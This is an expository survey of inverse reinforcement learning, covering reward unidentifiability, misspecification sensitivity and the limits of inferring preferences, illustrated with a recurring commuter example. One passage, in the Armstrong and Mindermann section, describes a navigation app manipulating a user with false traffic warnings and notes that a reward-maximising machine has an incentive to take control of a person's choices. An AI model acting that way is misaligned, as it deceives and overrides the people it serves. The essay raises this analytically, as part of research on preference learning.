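Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two reasons why we can't determine a reward from behaviour. The first, which they call representational unidentifiability, is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour in every possible environment. They assume a perfect optimiser whose reward depends only on where she is. For her, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four places are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, because adding a constant or changing the units never alters the best choice. Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial. The second, experimental unidentifiability, is that different rewards can produce the same behaviour in the environment we watched but different behaviour in another, as the scenery and sleep rewards do in June.

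Their example is a walker in a maze who always takes the shortest path to a place x. This could mean that only x is rewarding, or that another place, y, is also mildly rewarding and the walker goes through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to x. Moving the walls shows which explanation is right. In one rearranged maze, the walker prefers y when x is at least eleven steps away and y is at most four, which also indicates how much the walker values y compared with x.

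Amin and Singh measured how inaccurate reward estimates can be when they are based on behaviour in a single maze. They simulated walkers on a grid of 100 squares, with one square worth 10, five squares worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. They applied Ng and Russell's maximum margin rule to each of 100 random mazes, with various settings. Even with the best combination of maze and setting, the least accurate estimate for any square was off by more than 5 on average. The walkers were perfect optimisers and the learner saw their entire policy, so neither human error nor lack of data can explain the result.

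### What different kinds of data leave open

Behaviour is only one source of evidence about what someone wants. We could also show her two journeys and ask which she prefers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses this sort of comparison. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) worked out what unlimited data of each kind would still leave undetermined about the reward. They allow a reward to depend on the outcome of an action as well as on the state and the action.

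| Unlimited data of this kind | What it leaves undetermined |
|---|---|
| Noisy choices between parts of journeys | Only the rewards of impossible events |
| Noisy choices between whole journeys | Potential shaping that gives every starting point the same potential; rewards of events that never come up |
| Choices between lotteries over whole journeys | The same, and also the scale of the reward |
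| Behaviour of a noisily rational person | All potential shaping; how reward divides among the chance outcomes of an action; rewards of events that never come up |
| Behaviour of a perfect optimiser | Any change that keeps her actions optimal in the states she visits |

Of the types of data compared, noisy choices between trajectory segments leave the least ambiguity about the reward function, and the behaviour of a perfect optimiser leaves the most. Some pairs of data types can't be ranked this way. For example, choices between lotteries determine how reward is divided among chance outcomes but not its scale, while noisy behaviour determines the scale but not the division.

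Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfectly consistent ones. If someone picks the better of two journeys 73 per cent of the time, the gap between them is 1, and if she picks it 95 per cent of the time, the gap is about 3. If she never makes a mistake, we learn which journey she prefers but not by how much. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the form of the noise. We could not convert frequencies into gaps this way for someone whose mistakes follow a different pattern from the one assumed here.

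Whether an ambiguity in the reward matters depends on how we will use the reward. Skalse and colleagues call a data source sufficient for a purpose if all rewards that would produce the same data would also give the same result. Almost every source in their comparison is sufficient for finding the best policy in the environment where we collected the data. Potential shaping and an unknown scale don't change which policy is best there.

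Consistent comparisons show only the order in which a person ranks outcomes, not how much more she values one than another. Suppose a commuter prefers taking the scenic road and arriving on time to taking the fast road, and prefers the fast road to taking the scenic road and arriving late. The scenic road gets her to work on time with probability 0.7. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 for these three outcomes fit her ranking and make the scenic road the better choice, with an average reward of 7 against 5. Rewards of 10, 9 and 0 also fit her ranking but make the fast road better, by 9 to 7.

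Using the reward in a changed environment is much riskier. Noisy behaviour reveals the average reward of the scenic road but not how the reward divides between arriving on time and arriving late. A learner could infer rewards of 30 for arriving on time and −70 for arriving late, which average zero if she is on time 70 per cent of the time. If traffic gets slightly worse and she is on time only 60 per cent of the time, the average falls to −10. With rewards of 3,000 and −7,000, it would fall to −1,000. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities change at all, a reward that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can have any average value under the new probabilities. A sensible learner might well avoid such extreme rewards, but only by relying on its own built-in preferences among reward functions.

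This failure disappears if we require the reward to depend only on the state and the action, but the ambiguity from potential shaping remains, as the scenery and sleep rewards show. Combining two sources of data helps when each resolves an ambiguity that the other leaves. However, Skalse and colleagues found that most sources leave similar ambiguities when the environment is fixed.

The ambiguity matters most to someone who wants to know what a person values. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that anyone will ever eliminate it entirely outside very narrow domains.

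### Assuming part of the answer

Economists usually remove the ambiguity with an anchor action, an action whose reward they already know in every state. In Rust's 1987 model of a bus depot, the anchor is replacing an engine, and its price is an input to the model. Kang goes through the proof that one anchor per state is enough. The log choice ratios give the value of every other action relative to the anchor. The anchor's known reward then yields an equation for the value of each state:

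V(s) = R(s, anchor) − log π(anchor | s) + γ × (the average of V(s′) after the anchor action)

This equation has exactly one solution. Once we know the values of the states, we can subtract the discounted future value from each Q to get the rewards.

For the second commuter, suppose the fast road is the anchor and we set its reward to zero in both states. The equation then gives each state a value of 2.63 and the scenic road a reward of 1, which is the scenery explanation. If we instead set the fast road's reward to 1 when she is rested and −1 when she is tired, we recover the sleep explanation. The data are identical in both cases, so the explanation we recover depends on the reward we assume for the anchor.

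Kang describes the anchor as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent. This is fair for a fixed environment, where some reward with the anchor at zero will fit any noisily rational policy, but it would not help in June. An economist can look up the price of an engine but not the value of the pleasure of a tired drive down the fast road, and setting that pleasure to zero for convenience can produce the wrong prediction.

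Another assumption is that reward depends only on the state, as in the adversarial method of Fu and colleagues. Cao and colleagues tightened the conditions given by Fu's group, which were too imprecise on some readings. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them from some third state, depending on which action she chooses there. If each action in a given state always has the same result, a state-only reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when chains of these links connect all the states. When actions have uncertain results, a similar theorem holds if each state offers at least as many genuinely different actions as there are possible next states.

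Some ordinary cases don't meet the linking condition. Suppose a person's mornings and evenings strictly alternate. With a discount factor of 0.5, we could add 1 to the reward of every morning and subtract 2 from the reward of every evening without changing her behaviour. She can never choose a morning over an evening, so we can't tell from her choices how she compares them.

The second commuter's two states meet the condition, and the state-only assumption leads to the sleep explanation. Two standard remedies therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same record. An anchor at zero implies that she likes the scenery, while a state-only reward implies that she likes her sleep. The state-only assumption can at least be tested. Each road leads to the same kind of morning however she slept, so a state-only reward requires her to take the scenic road equally often when rested and when tired.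 If she took it 73 per cent of the time when rested and 60 per cent when tired, no state-only reward would fit. Passing the test proves little, though, because someone who likes the scenery would pass it too.

Assuming that rewards are simple can also rule out some that would otherwise fit the behaviour. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, consider people whose rewards may change over time, which adds ambiguity at every step. Their sparsity prior assumes that changes are rare. The algorithm works backwards from the end of the record, explaining as long a stretch as possible with one unchanging reward before switching to another. They prove that this finds the smallest possible number of switches in reasonable computing time. Their rank prior assumes that a few unknown features account for all the rewards. Finding the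 smallest number of features is harder, so they solve an easier approximation instead.

Both priors recovered accurate rewards in simulated grids, where the researchers could check them. The priors are a form of Occam's razor and work if the person's tastes are simple. But a commuter whose mood changes weekly could easily be mistaken for one whose taste changed once in spring.

### Watching the same person somewhere else

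New evidence can replace some of these assumptions. If we observed the second commuter in June and she still took the scenic road 73 per cent of the time, we could rule out the sleep explanation. If she took it only 27 per cent of the time, we could rule out the scenery explanation.

Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour in two environments is generally enough to identify a reward function. If the same reward applies in both, and the transition probabilities or discount factors differ in the right way, at most one reward function fits both policies, apart from a harmless constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the condition in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong one. With many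 actions this rarely happens by chance, because the two potentials must satisfy an equation for every action in every state but provide only two adjustable numbers per state.

The two policies may also come from two people. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines this case further. Suppose a more patient driver, with a discount factor of 0.9 instead of 0.5, uses the same roads before June. If both drivers like the scenery, both take the scenic road 73 per cent of the time. If both like their sleep, the patient driver takes the scenic road 86 per cent of the time, because he puts more weight on the next morning. This comparison works only if the two drivers want exactly the same things and we know how patient each is. These assumptions are plausible for two copies of a program but much less so for two people.

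A deadline can provide similar information when we observe only one person. If nothing after a certain day matters to her, her choices on that day reflect immediate reward alone. On that day, the scenery lover still takes the scenic road 73 per cent of the time, while the driver who values sleep picks a road at random. Cao and colleagues give exact conditions for this case. Her reward must not change as the deadline approaches, we must know what the final state is worth to her, and her actions must be able to take her through a sufficiently varied set of states. We would also need to watch her approach many such deadlines.

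All these results assume perfect knowledge of the policies, and small errors can grow when the environments are nearly alike. Suppose June had changed little, so that she slept badly after one scenic drive in twenty and well after one fast drive in twenty. The scenery explanation still predicts 73 per cent, and the sleep explanation now predicts 71. Telling these apart with any confidence would take roughly 2,000 mornings, or about eight years of commuting, and her tastes would have to stay the same throughout.

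A learner with complete control over the environment could do much better. Amin and Singh prove that the number of environments needed grows only logarithmically with the number of places and the accuracy required. Their procedure first offers the person direct choices between pairs of places, halving the list of candidates each time until it finds her favourite and her least favourite. It then offers her a choice between each remaining place and a gamble on those two, and adjusts the odds until she is indifferent. For 100 places and an accuracy of one per cent, about twenty environments would be enough. Amin and Singh concede that no real learner could rearrange a person's world so freely.

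### Deciding without knowing the reward

Sometimes we can answer a practical question without settling on one reward. Suppose the county introduces a toll on the scenic road, and we know that paying it lowers the second commuter's reward by one unit. Under the scenery explanation, the toll cancels her preference, so she takes each road half the time. The sleep explanation gives the same prediction, because the toll exactly offsets the better morning to come. So does every other reward that fits her old behaviour. The toll changes them all by the same known amount and doesn't affect the transition probabilities, so they still differ only by potential shaping.

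Economists call such what-if predictions counterfactuals. The pollen and toll predictions are both counterfactuals, but her past behaviour determines only the toll prediction. *Counterfactual Analysis in Empirical Games* (2024) lists work by Myrto Kalouptsidi, Paul Scott and Eduardo Souza-Rodrigues (2021) among several papers on whether a given counterfactual can be identified from the data in models of sequential choice.

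We can also compare policies in an unchanged environment. Taking the scenic road every day is worth two units more to the second commuter than taking the fast road every day, whether she likes the scenery or her sleep. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that the logarithm of the policy, which ranks policies correctly here, also gives the exact difference in value between any two of them. It also derives estimates of such quantities that correct for the bias flexible machine learning models can introduce.

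A machine must still act when the rewards that fit the observed behaviour disagree. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort the existing approaches into three groups. Some methods pick any reward that fits, which often fails in new environments. Others choose the policy whose worst result across all the fitting rewards is least bad, which can be too cautious and is hard to compute. The rest average over the fitting rewards, which requires deciding how much weight to give each one.

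Lazzati and Metelli show that if we give equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1, we implicitly treat some policies as more likely than others before seeing any behaviour. They construct weights that avoid this bias in the environment where the demonstrator acted, and calculate the average reward under them exactly. If the demonstrator is a perfect optimiser, the average reward in the states she visited is 1 for the action she took and 0 for every other action. If she is noisily rational in the maximum entropy sense, the average reward is the logarithm of her policy.

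If the behavioural model is right, planning with the average reward gives the best policy in the original environment, but in a new environment it mostly replays what the demonstrator did. Lazzati and Metelli tested this on a grid with reversed controls, where "right" moved the program left, and the program still tried to repeat the demonstrated actions. For the second commuter, averaging amounts to assuming that she likes the scenery. A car that planned with the average reward would keep taking the scenic road through June, even if she had taken that road only so that she could sleep.

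## Proofs about people whose reasoning is unknown or wrongly modelled

The theorems about potential shaping assume that the learner knows a person's planner, which is how she turns her preferences into behaviour, but nobody knows this about a real commuter. If the learner has to infer her planner along with her reward function, her behaviour puts no limit on what she might want. If the learner assumes a planner that is nearly right, the inferred reward may be nearly right or badly wrong, depending on what else the learner can assume about her preferences.

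### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, assume that the learner knows the person's environment and her complete policy, π. It can therefore predict everything she will do, and watching her would teach it nothing more. Its task is to split π into a planner, p, and a reward function, R, such that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a pair compatible with the policy.

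The people in the model do not choose at random, so suppose the first commuter now follows a strict rule. She takes the fast road when she has a meeting at nine and the scenic road on every other day. A sensible observer might conclude that she likes the scenery but cares more about being on time for meetings, and that she plans reasonably well.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward into that policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the commuter's actual policy whatever her reward is. If she has this planner, her behaviour is compatible with loving the scenery, hating it, or wanting to crash the car. Her behaviour also does little to narrow down the planner, because it rules out only planners that could not produce her policy under any reward.

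Watching the commuter in more environments would not help. Amin and Singh could remove most of the ambiguity in a person's reward by changing her environment, but they assumed she was a perfect optimiser. Here, the complete policy can already include what the commuter would do if the roads changed, and the all-purpose planner reproduces that behaviour too.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some extra assumption. The same gap appears in the probabilities. To work out how likely the commuter's behaviour is under a given reward, a learner has to average over planners:

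P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

The sum runs over every planner p. It is undefined without P(p), the learner's prior probability for p.

A machine that acts for the commuter in this state of ignorance can give her only a weak guarantee of how well it will do. Regret is the difference between the most reward any policy could earn and what the machine's policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem about corrupted reward signals that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. Whatever policy the machine follows, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function.

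Suppose a car chooses one of two roads on one day, and each road has a reward between −1 and 1. The largest possible regret is 2, when the car takes a road worth −1 and the other is worth 1. A car that always takes the fast road risks this regret. A car that tosses a coin has an average regret of at most 1, and no strategy has a better worst case. The general reason is that a policy that does well under one reward function does badly under its negative. For a suitably chosen reward function, the policy's regrets under that function and its negative add up to at least the maximum regret, so one of them is at least half the maximum.

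### Three absurd explanations

Mathematicians call results like these "no free lunch" theorems, and they usually disappear once the learner prefers simple explanations. The planner in the proof looks contrived, so Occam's razor ought to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does not. They describe three pairs that fit any behaviour perfectly and say nothing sensible about what the person wants:

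- An indifferent planner with a reward of zero. The commuter wants nothing, and she would follow her rule whatever she wanted. A machine that accepts this has no reason to drive her anywhere.
- A greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. The fast road earns 1 on meeting days and the scenic road earns 1 on other days. A machine that maximises this reward copies her exactly.
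- An anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else. She hates every drive she chooses. A machine that maximises this reward takes the scenic road when she has a meeting and the fast road when she doesn't.

If the indifferent or the greedy explanation is true, she never makes a mistake, and if the anti-greedy one is true, she makes one every time she drives. None of the three explanations allows for a commuter who mostly gets what she wants but sometimes misjudges the traffic.

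### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A program for a compatible pair needs only a few more instructions to produce the person's policy, because it only has to run the planner on the reward. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But a program for the policy also needs only a few more instructions to produce each of the three absurd pairs. The greedy planner, for instance, needs only a loop that goes through the actions and keeps the best one. If the shortest program for the commuter's complete policy is a million bits long, no program for a compatible pair is much shorter, and the shortest programs for the absurd pairs are barely longer.

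Preferring simpler explanations also fails to distinguish a reward from its negative. If we reverse the sign of the commuter's reward in the sensible explanation and add an instruction for the planner to reverse it back, we get an explanation in which she hates scenery and punctuality but plans as though she loved them. This explanation fits her behaviour equally well and is almost as short.

The proof depends on the programming language. A language could be designed so that the single character "0" stands for the sensible explanation and every other pair takes pages. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the proof to languages in which the steps that build the absurd pairs add at most a small number of bits, c. What makes a language reasonable is an open problem, but this condition is mild because the steps are operations like negating a number or finding a maximum, which ordinary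 languages express briefly. A language that made the sensible explanation unusually short would have much of the answer built into it.

A larger gap is that the proof does not establish how long the sensible pair is. It shows only that the absurd pairs are within c bits of the shortest pair, and a standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit. If the sensible pair were twenty bits shorter than the absurd ones, the learner would favour it by about a million to one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be substantially longer than the absurd ones, which they conjecture and support with informal arguments. A proof would require a formal definition of "sensible", and finding one would solve most of the problem.

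Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible pair must record exactly how irrational the person is in every situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An explanation of these people has to include the size of the bias for each product. The policy already contains much of this information, since it includes what each person would pay. But they argue that dividing the policy into wants and mistakes requires further choices, which people make differently. In research they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed about the rational choice between certain gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann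 add that thinkers have looked for a simple rule for thousands of years without finding one.

This makes the conjecture plausible, though disagreement between people is weak evidence about the length of a program. If a person's brain keeps what she wants separate from how she plans, the shortest description of her behaviour might already have the same division, and the theorem doesn't rule out that reading off the sensible pair would then take very few extra bits.

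Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Penalising explanations that take a long time to compute would not exclude the indifferent planner, which runs as quickly as the policy itself. Requiring only the reward to be simple favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and requiring only the planner to be simple favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs, but the learner could then treat the commuter as indifferent on some days and greedy on others, and adjust the mixture until the complexities matched.

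### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that preferences can be inferred, because people do it all the time and often agree about who is being irrational. If the commuter misses her turning on a sleepy morning, nearly all her colleagues will call it a mistake. The theorems apply to people as much as to machines, so the colleagues cannot have worked this out from her behaviour and a bias towards simple explanations alone. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share normative assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

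Noisy rationality is a strong normative assumption because it leaves no room for systematic bias. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that researchers can find a small set of weaker assumptions that would allow them to learn the rest from data. For example, some attempts to learn the planner from data start with one close to noisy rationality and adjust it to fit a biased person.

It is unclear how much shared judgement can help a learner. The colleagues who agree about the missed turning may disagree about whether the commuter's Sunday resolution to drive calmly or her Monday rush better reflects what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann use such disagreements as evidence that sensible explanations are complex. Even when the colleagues agree, they could all be wrong about her, because agreement shows only that they make the same assumptions.

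Looking inside the person's reasoning could replace some of these assumptions. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, but he bets as though his is even stronger. She calls his bet. She may want to win money and believe from the odds that her hand is better, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe from his confidence that his hand is better. The two rewards are exact opposites, but both fit her choice. If Alice were a computer program, its code might show which reward she had. In the first case, it would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if that chance was above a half. In the second, it would estimate the chance from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below a half. But anyone reading the code would still have to assume that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represents that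 chance, and a human brain has no such labels.

The same ambiguity makes it hard to tell whether a machine is serving a person or manipulating her. Suppose a navigation app scares the commuter off the scenic road with false traffic warnings. Her complete policy includes how she reacts to such warnings. In one explanation compatible with that policy, she wants the fast road whenever a warning appears, so the app has done nothing wrong. In another, she wants the scenic road throughout, and the app has overridden her preference. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting a person in a situation where her own policy leads to high regret, so whether the app has done this depends on which reward the learner has chosen. They also point out that a machine with the right reward has an incentive to take control, because if the person isn't perfectly rational, steering her choices will earn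 more of that reward than leaving them to her.

### Unlimited data and computing power

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion without a theorem in a post on the Alignment Forum. He imagined a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The learner has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy goal inference problem" and thinks it remains wide open.

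To drive better than the commuter, a machine needs a model of her mistakes so that it can leave them out. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Researchers normally judge a machine learning model by how well it predicts, but this test can't identify the right error model, because a model that treats her missed turnings as mistakes can predict the same driving as one that treats them as preferences.

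The error models in use are simple, and most add random noise to otherwise rational choices. Christiano objects that human decisions instead come from a messy set of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction. If someone found a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising, he thinks it would probably be something like reproductive success, which few people would want a machine to pursue for them. Cognitive science might also show that the question has no well-defined answer.

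Christiano makes an exception for narrow tasks, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He suggests that inference may work well for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. His argument shows only that more data and faster computers would not solve the harder problem, not that it has no solution.

Asking the commuter what she wants does not avoid the difficulty either, because her answers are also behaviour and are already in the table. To learn from them, the machine needs a model of how what she says relates to what she wants, including when she is mistaken about herself or says what she thinks will please.

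### Ways for a model to be wrong

In practice, the planner that a learner assumes will not be quite right. According to Skalse and Abate, a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. They also note that data from people differ measurably from data that the standard models generate.

Some errors concern the person's situation. If the council closes the scenic road for a week and the learner doesn't know, it will infer that the commuter no longer likes the scenery. Skalse and Abate cite work by Rachel Freedman and colleagues (2020), who found that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic for inference. The learner may also be wrong about what the commuter knows. She might take the fast road one morning only because she hasn't heard that it is flooded. Deciding what counts as an action also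 requires an assumption, since a driver who swerves by reflex may reveal nothing about her values.

Other errors concern how she plans. Suppose she has nine days to renew her driving licence and does it on the ninth. If waiting makes her slightly worse off, a perfectly rational person in her position would renew it on the first day or not at all. A learner that assumes noisy rationality will treat each day of delay as evidence that she hardly cares about driving, though people often put off things that matter to them. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming noisy rationality damaged inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

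Checking a model's predictions may not expose such errors. Suppose a clerk studies tax law for 99 evenings and sits an exam on the hundredth. A model in which he loves tax law predicts 99 of the 100 evenings correctly. A model that includes the exam but is slightly wrong about how he organises his time might get three evenings wrong, and so score worse even though it is right about his goal. Cancelling the exam would show which model was better. But no such test would help with a smoker who keeps smoking in every circumstance because he expects to relapse whatever he does, since a model in which he values smoking would predict his behaviour well in all of them.

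### Which errors the standard models tolerate

These examples leave open how much error is too much. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a precise definition. Let f be the learner's behavioural model, let g be the process that really produces the person's behaviour, and let R* be her true reward. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at a reward, R_h, that explains her behaviour under its own model:

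f(R_h) = g(R*)

The learner's model is robust to this misspecification if every R_h that satisfies the equation is close enough to R*. Skalse and Abate also require that the model would give a close enough answer if it were correct, and that it can account for any policy the real process could produce.

They used two standards for whether two rewards are "close enough". The lenient standard requires the rewards to have the same best policies. The strict standard requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

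| Learner's model | Errors it tolerates under the lenient standard | Errors it tolerates under the strict standard |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect optimality | None | None; it can't recover the full ranking even when it is correct |
| Noisy rationality | Any pattern of mistakes, if the person takes the best action most often and every other action sometimes | A wrong noise level only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but they have no simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

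Assuming noisy rationality works much better than assuming perfect optimality. Noisy rationality here means the version with ordinary Q values, as in Ramachandran and Amir's method. A car that only needs to identify the commuter's favourite road can do so even with a quite wrong model of her mistakes, provided that she takes that road more often than any other.

A wrong noise level only rescales the reward, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The size of the error can still matter if the learner expects some randomness. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the demonstrator's behaviour then falls short of what the learner counts as ideal by an amount that grows roughly with the square of the error.

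This tolerance does not extend to noise that varies from state to state. Suppose the gap in value between the second commuter's roads is 1 every morning, but she chooses with β at 1 when rested and 0.5 when tired. A learner that assumes a β of 1 throughout will infer a gap of 1 on rested mornings and 0.5 on tired ones. It will identify the best road in both cases, but will wrongly infer that she loses less from a bad choice when tired. This error could matter if the learner can help her on only some mornings.

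None of the models is robust to an error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities under either standard. Skalse and Abate, who published this result, expected that nearly correct values would still give similar policies, but they left the question for later work.

### How a tiny error can reverse a preference

Answering it required a way to measure how far apart two rewards are. Subtracting their numbers is misleading. Rewards of 0 and 1,000 for two roads express the same preference as rewards of 0 and 1, though the numbers are far apart. Rewards of 0 and 0.001 are numerically close to rewards of 0.001 and 0 but express the opposite preference.

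*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how far apart two rewards are with a STARC metric. The metric treats rewards as equivalent if they differ only by potential shaping or by how the reward divides among the chance outcomes of an action, and it replaces each reward with the smallest equivalent one. It then scales both rewards to the same length and takes half the straight-line distance between them. At a distance of 0 the two rewards rank all policies identically, at about 0.5 the rankings are close to unrelated, and at 1 they are opposite. If the true rewards for two roads are 0 and 1, inferred rewards of 0 and 10 are at distance 0, and inferred rewards of 1 and 0 are at distance 1. A small distance guarantees that acting on the inferred reward won't leave the person much worse off than acting on the true one.

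Skalse and Abate prove that if the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next. The same holds for any error in the transition probabilities.

To see why, suppose the commuter can stop at a café on her way home. Her discount factor is 0.89, but the learner assumes 0.90. The learner could add 90 to her reward for stopping at the café and subtract 100 from her reward for driving on one step later. At 0.90 these changes cancel, because 90 − 0.90 × 100 = 0, so the altered reward predicts the same behaviour and the learner can't use the data to rule it out. At her real discount factor, stopping becomes more attractive by 90 − 0.89 × 100 = 1. With 9,000 and 10,000 in place of 90 and 100, it becomes more attractive by 100, which could outweigh everything else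 she cares about on the way home. Reversing the signs would make stopping less attractive by the same amount.

Errors in the transition probabilities have a similar effect. In another of Skalse and Abate's examples, a robot moves across a slippery grid. When it tries to go right, it is equally likely to land on the square directly to the right or on either of the two diagonal squares next to that one. The move is worth 1 on average if every landing earns 1, but also if landing directly to the right earns −1 and landing on a diagonal earns 2. On a grid that isn't slippery, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

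Skalse and Abate also prove that no behavioural model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward can guarantee a good answer when the observed policy is slightly wrong. With β at 1, a commuter who values the fast road 0.01 more than the scenic one takes it 50.25 per cent of the time, and one who values it 0.01 less takes it 49.75 per cent of the time. A small error in measuring a commuter's behaviour can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This matters little when the commuter barely cares which road she takes, but ruling out small rewards doesn't restore the guarantee, because potential shaping can make the numbers in a reward arbitrarily large while the underlying preference stays weak.

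These are worst cases, and under Skalse and Abate's definition a single bad reward function is enough to show that a model is not robust. A sensible learner would be unlikely to infer that a coffee is worth 9,000 units and that leaving the café carries a penalty of 10,000. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the reward functions considered could avoid some of their negative results, but we would then have to be sure that the restriction didn't exclude the person's true reward function.

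### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reached a more hopeful answer under stronger assumptions. They describe the reward by parameters θ and assume that the data and the correct behavioural model would determine θ uniquely, which sets aside the ambiguities behind the café example. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true θ.

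They measure the error in the behavioural model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy, which is zero when the model gives every choice the right probability. If a commuter takes the fast road 80 per cent of the time, a model that predicts 73 per cent has a divergence of 0.013, and one that predicts 50 per cent has 0.19.

Their first theorem applies when actions vary continuously, as a driver's speed does. For any set of data and any divergence above zero, however small, there could be a person who stays within that divergence of the learner's model but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. The proof uses an unusual person who departs from the model only at or very near the actions in the data. An example would be a driver who loves going slowly but has a fixation on 113 kilometres an hour, and whose speed the learner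 happens to record only when she is doing 113. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice.

Their second theorem excludes them by assuming strong log-concavity. This means that the logarithm of the probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount, c. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises never becomes more attractive again. The theorem then gives

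average squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

Halving the divergence of the behavioural model therefore halves the limit on the squared error. The assumption can fail even in simple settings, such as a small grid described by Hong and colleagues where going up is the best move if θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

They also show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in a discount factor or in a person's beliefs about the transition probabilities. This seems to contradict Skalse and Abate, but the limits are loose. With two roads, rewards no larger than 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the formula allows a divergence of about 3.6. That is nearly twenty times the divergence of the model that predicted 50 per cent for the commuter, so the guarantee alone gives little reassurance even when the mistake is small.

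The experiments are more encouraging. In three simulated grids, a walker could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer place worth 1, with lava to avoid and a 30 per cent chance of slipping at each step. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Hong and colleagues made the walker underestimate the chance of slipping, or care too little about the future. As they gradually increased either bias, the error in the inferred value also rose gradually. They found the same pattern in the video game Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad from the flights of simulated pilots who had false beliefs about their engines or were still learning to fly.

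Hong and colleagues then recorded ten people playing a version of the game and trained a program to imitate them. The players often failed to allow for gravity and crashed before they reached the pad. A learner that assumed near-perfect flying misjudged where the players were trying to land. Its estimate improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the imitated behaviour into its model.

In each of these tests, the learner had to infer only one number, and the researchers knew the right answer. They also improved the learner's model by giving it the players' actual behaviour, including their mistakes. If a player's goals were unknown, the learner would have no such guide to which landings were mistakes.

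Skalse and Abate criticise the theory behind the tests, arguing that most real problems have no unique best-fitting reward, that opposite preferences can be separated by only a small squared distance, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when strong log-concavity normally holds. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, and warn that someone who relied on their guarantee where its conditions fail could make a catastrophic error without knowing it.

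Much of the disagreement is about how many reward functions the learner has to consider. Suppose it assumes that the second commuter's reward depends only on how she slept. She takes the scenic road, which helps her sleep, 73 per cent of the time. If her discount factor is 0.4 and the learner assumes 0.5, it will infer that a rested morning is worth 2 units more to her than a tired one, when the true figure is 2.5. The error is modest, and the learner still correctly infers that she prefers to be rested. But if she takes the scenic road for the view, the learner will be wrong about what she wants even if it uses her exact discount factor.

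## Choosing what to ask: active learning of preferences

A learner can't tell from the second commuter's driving before June whether she takes the scenic road for the view or because it helps her sleep, but it could ask her which road she would take if she slept equally well after both. Active learning is a way of choosing such questions so that the learner needs to ask fewer.

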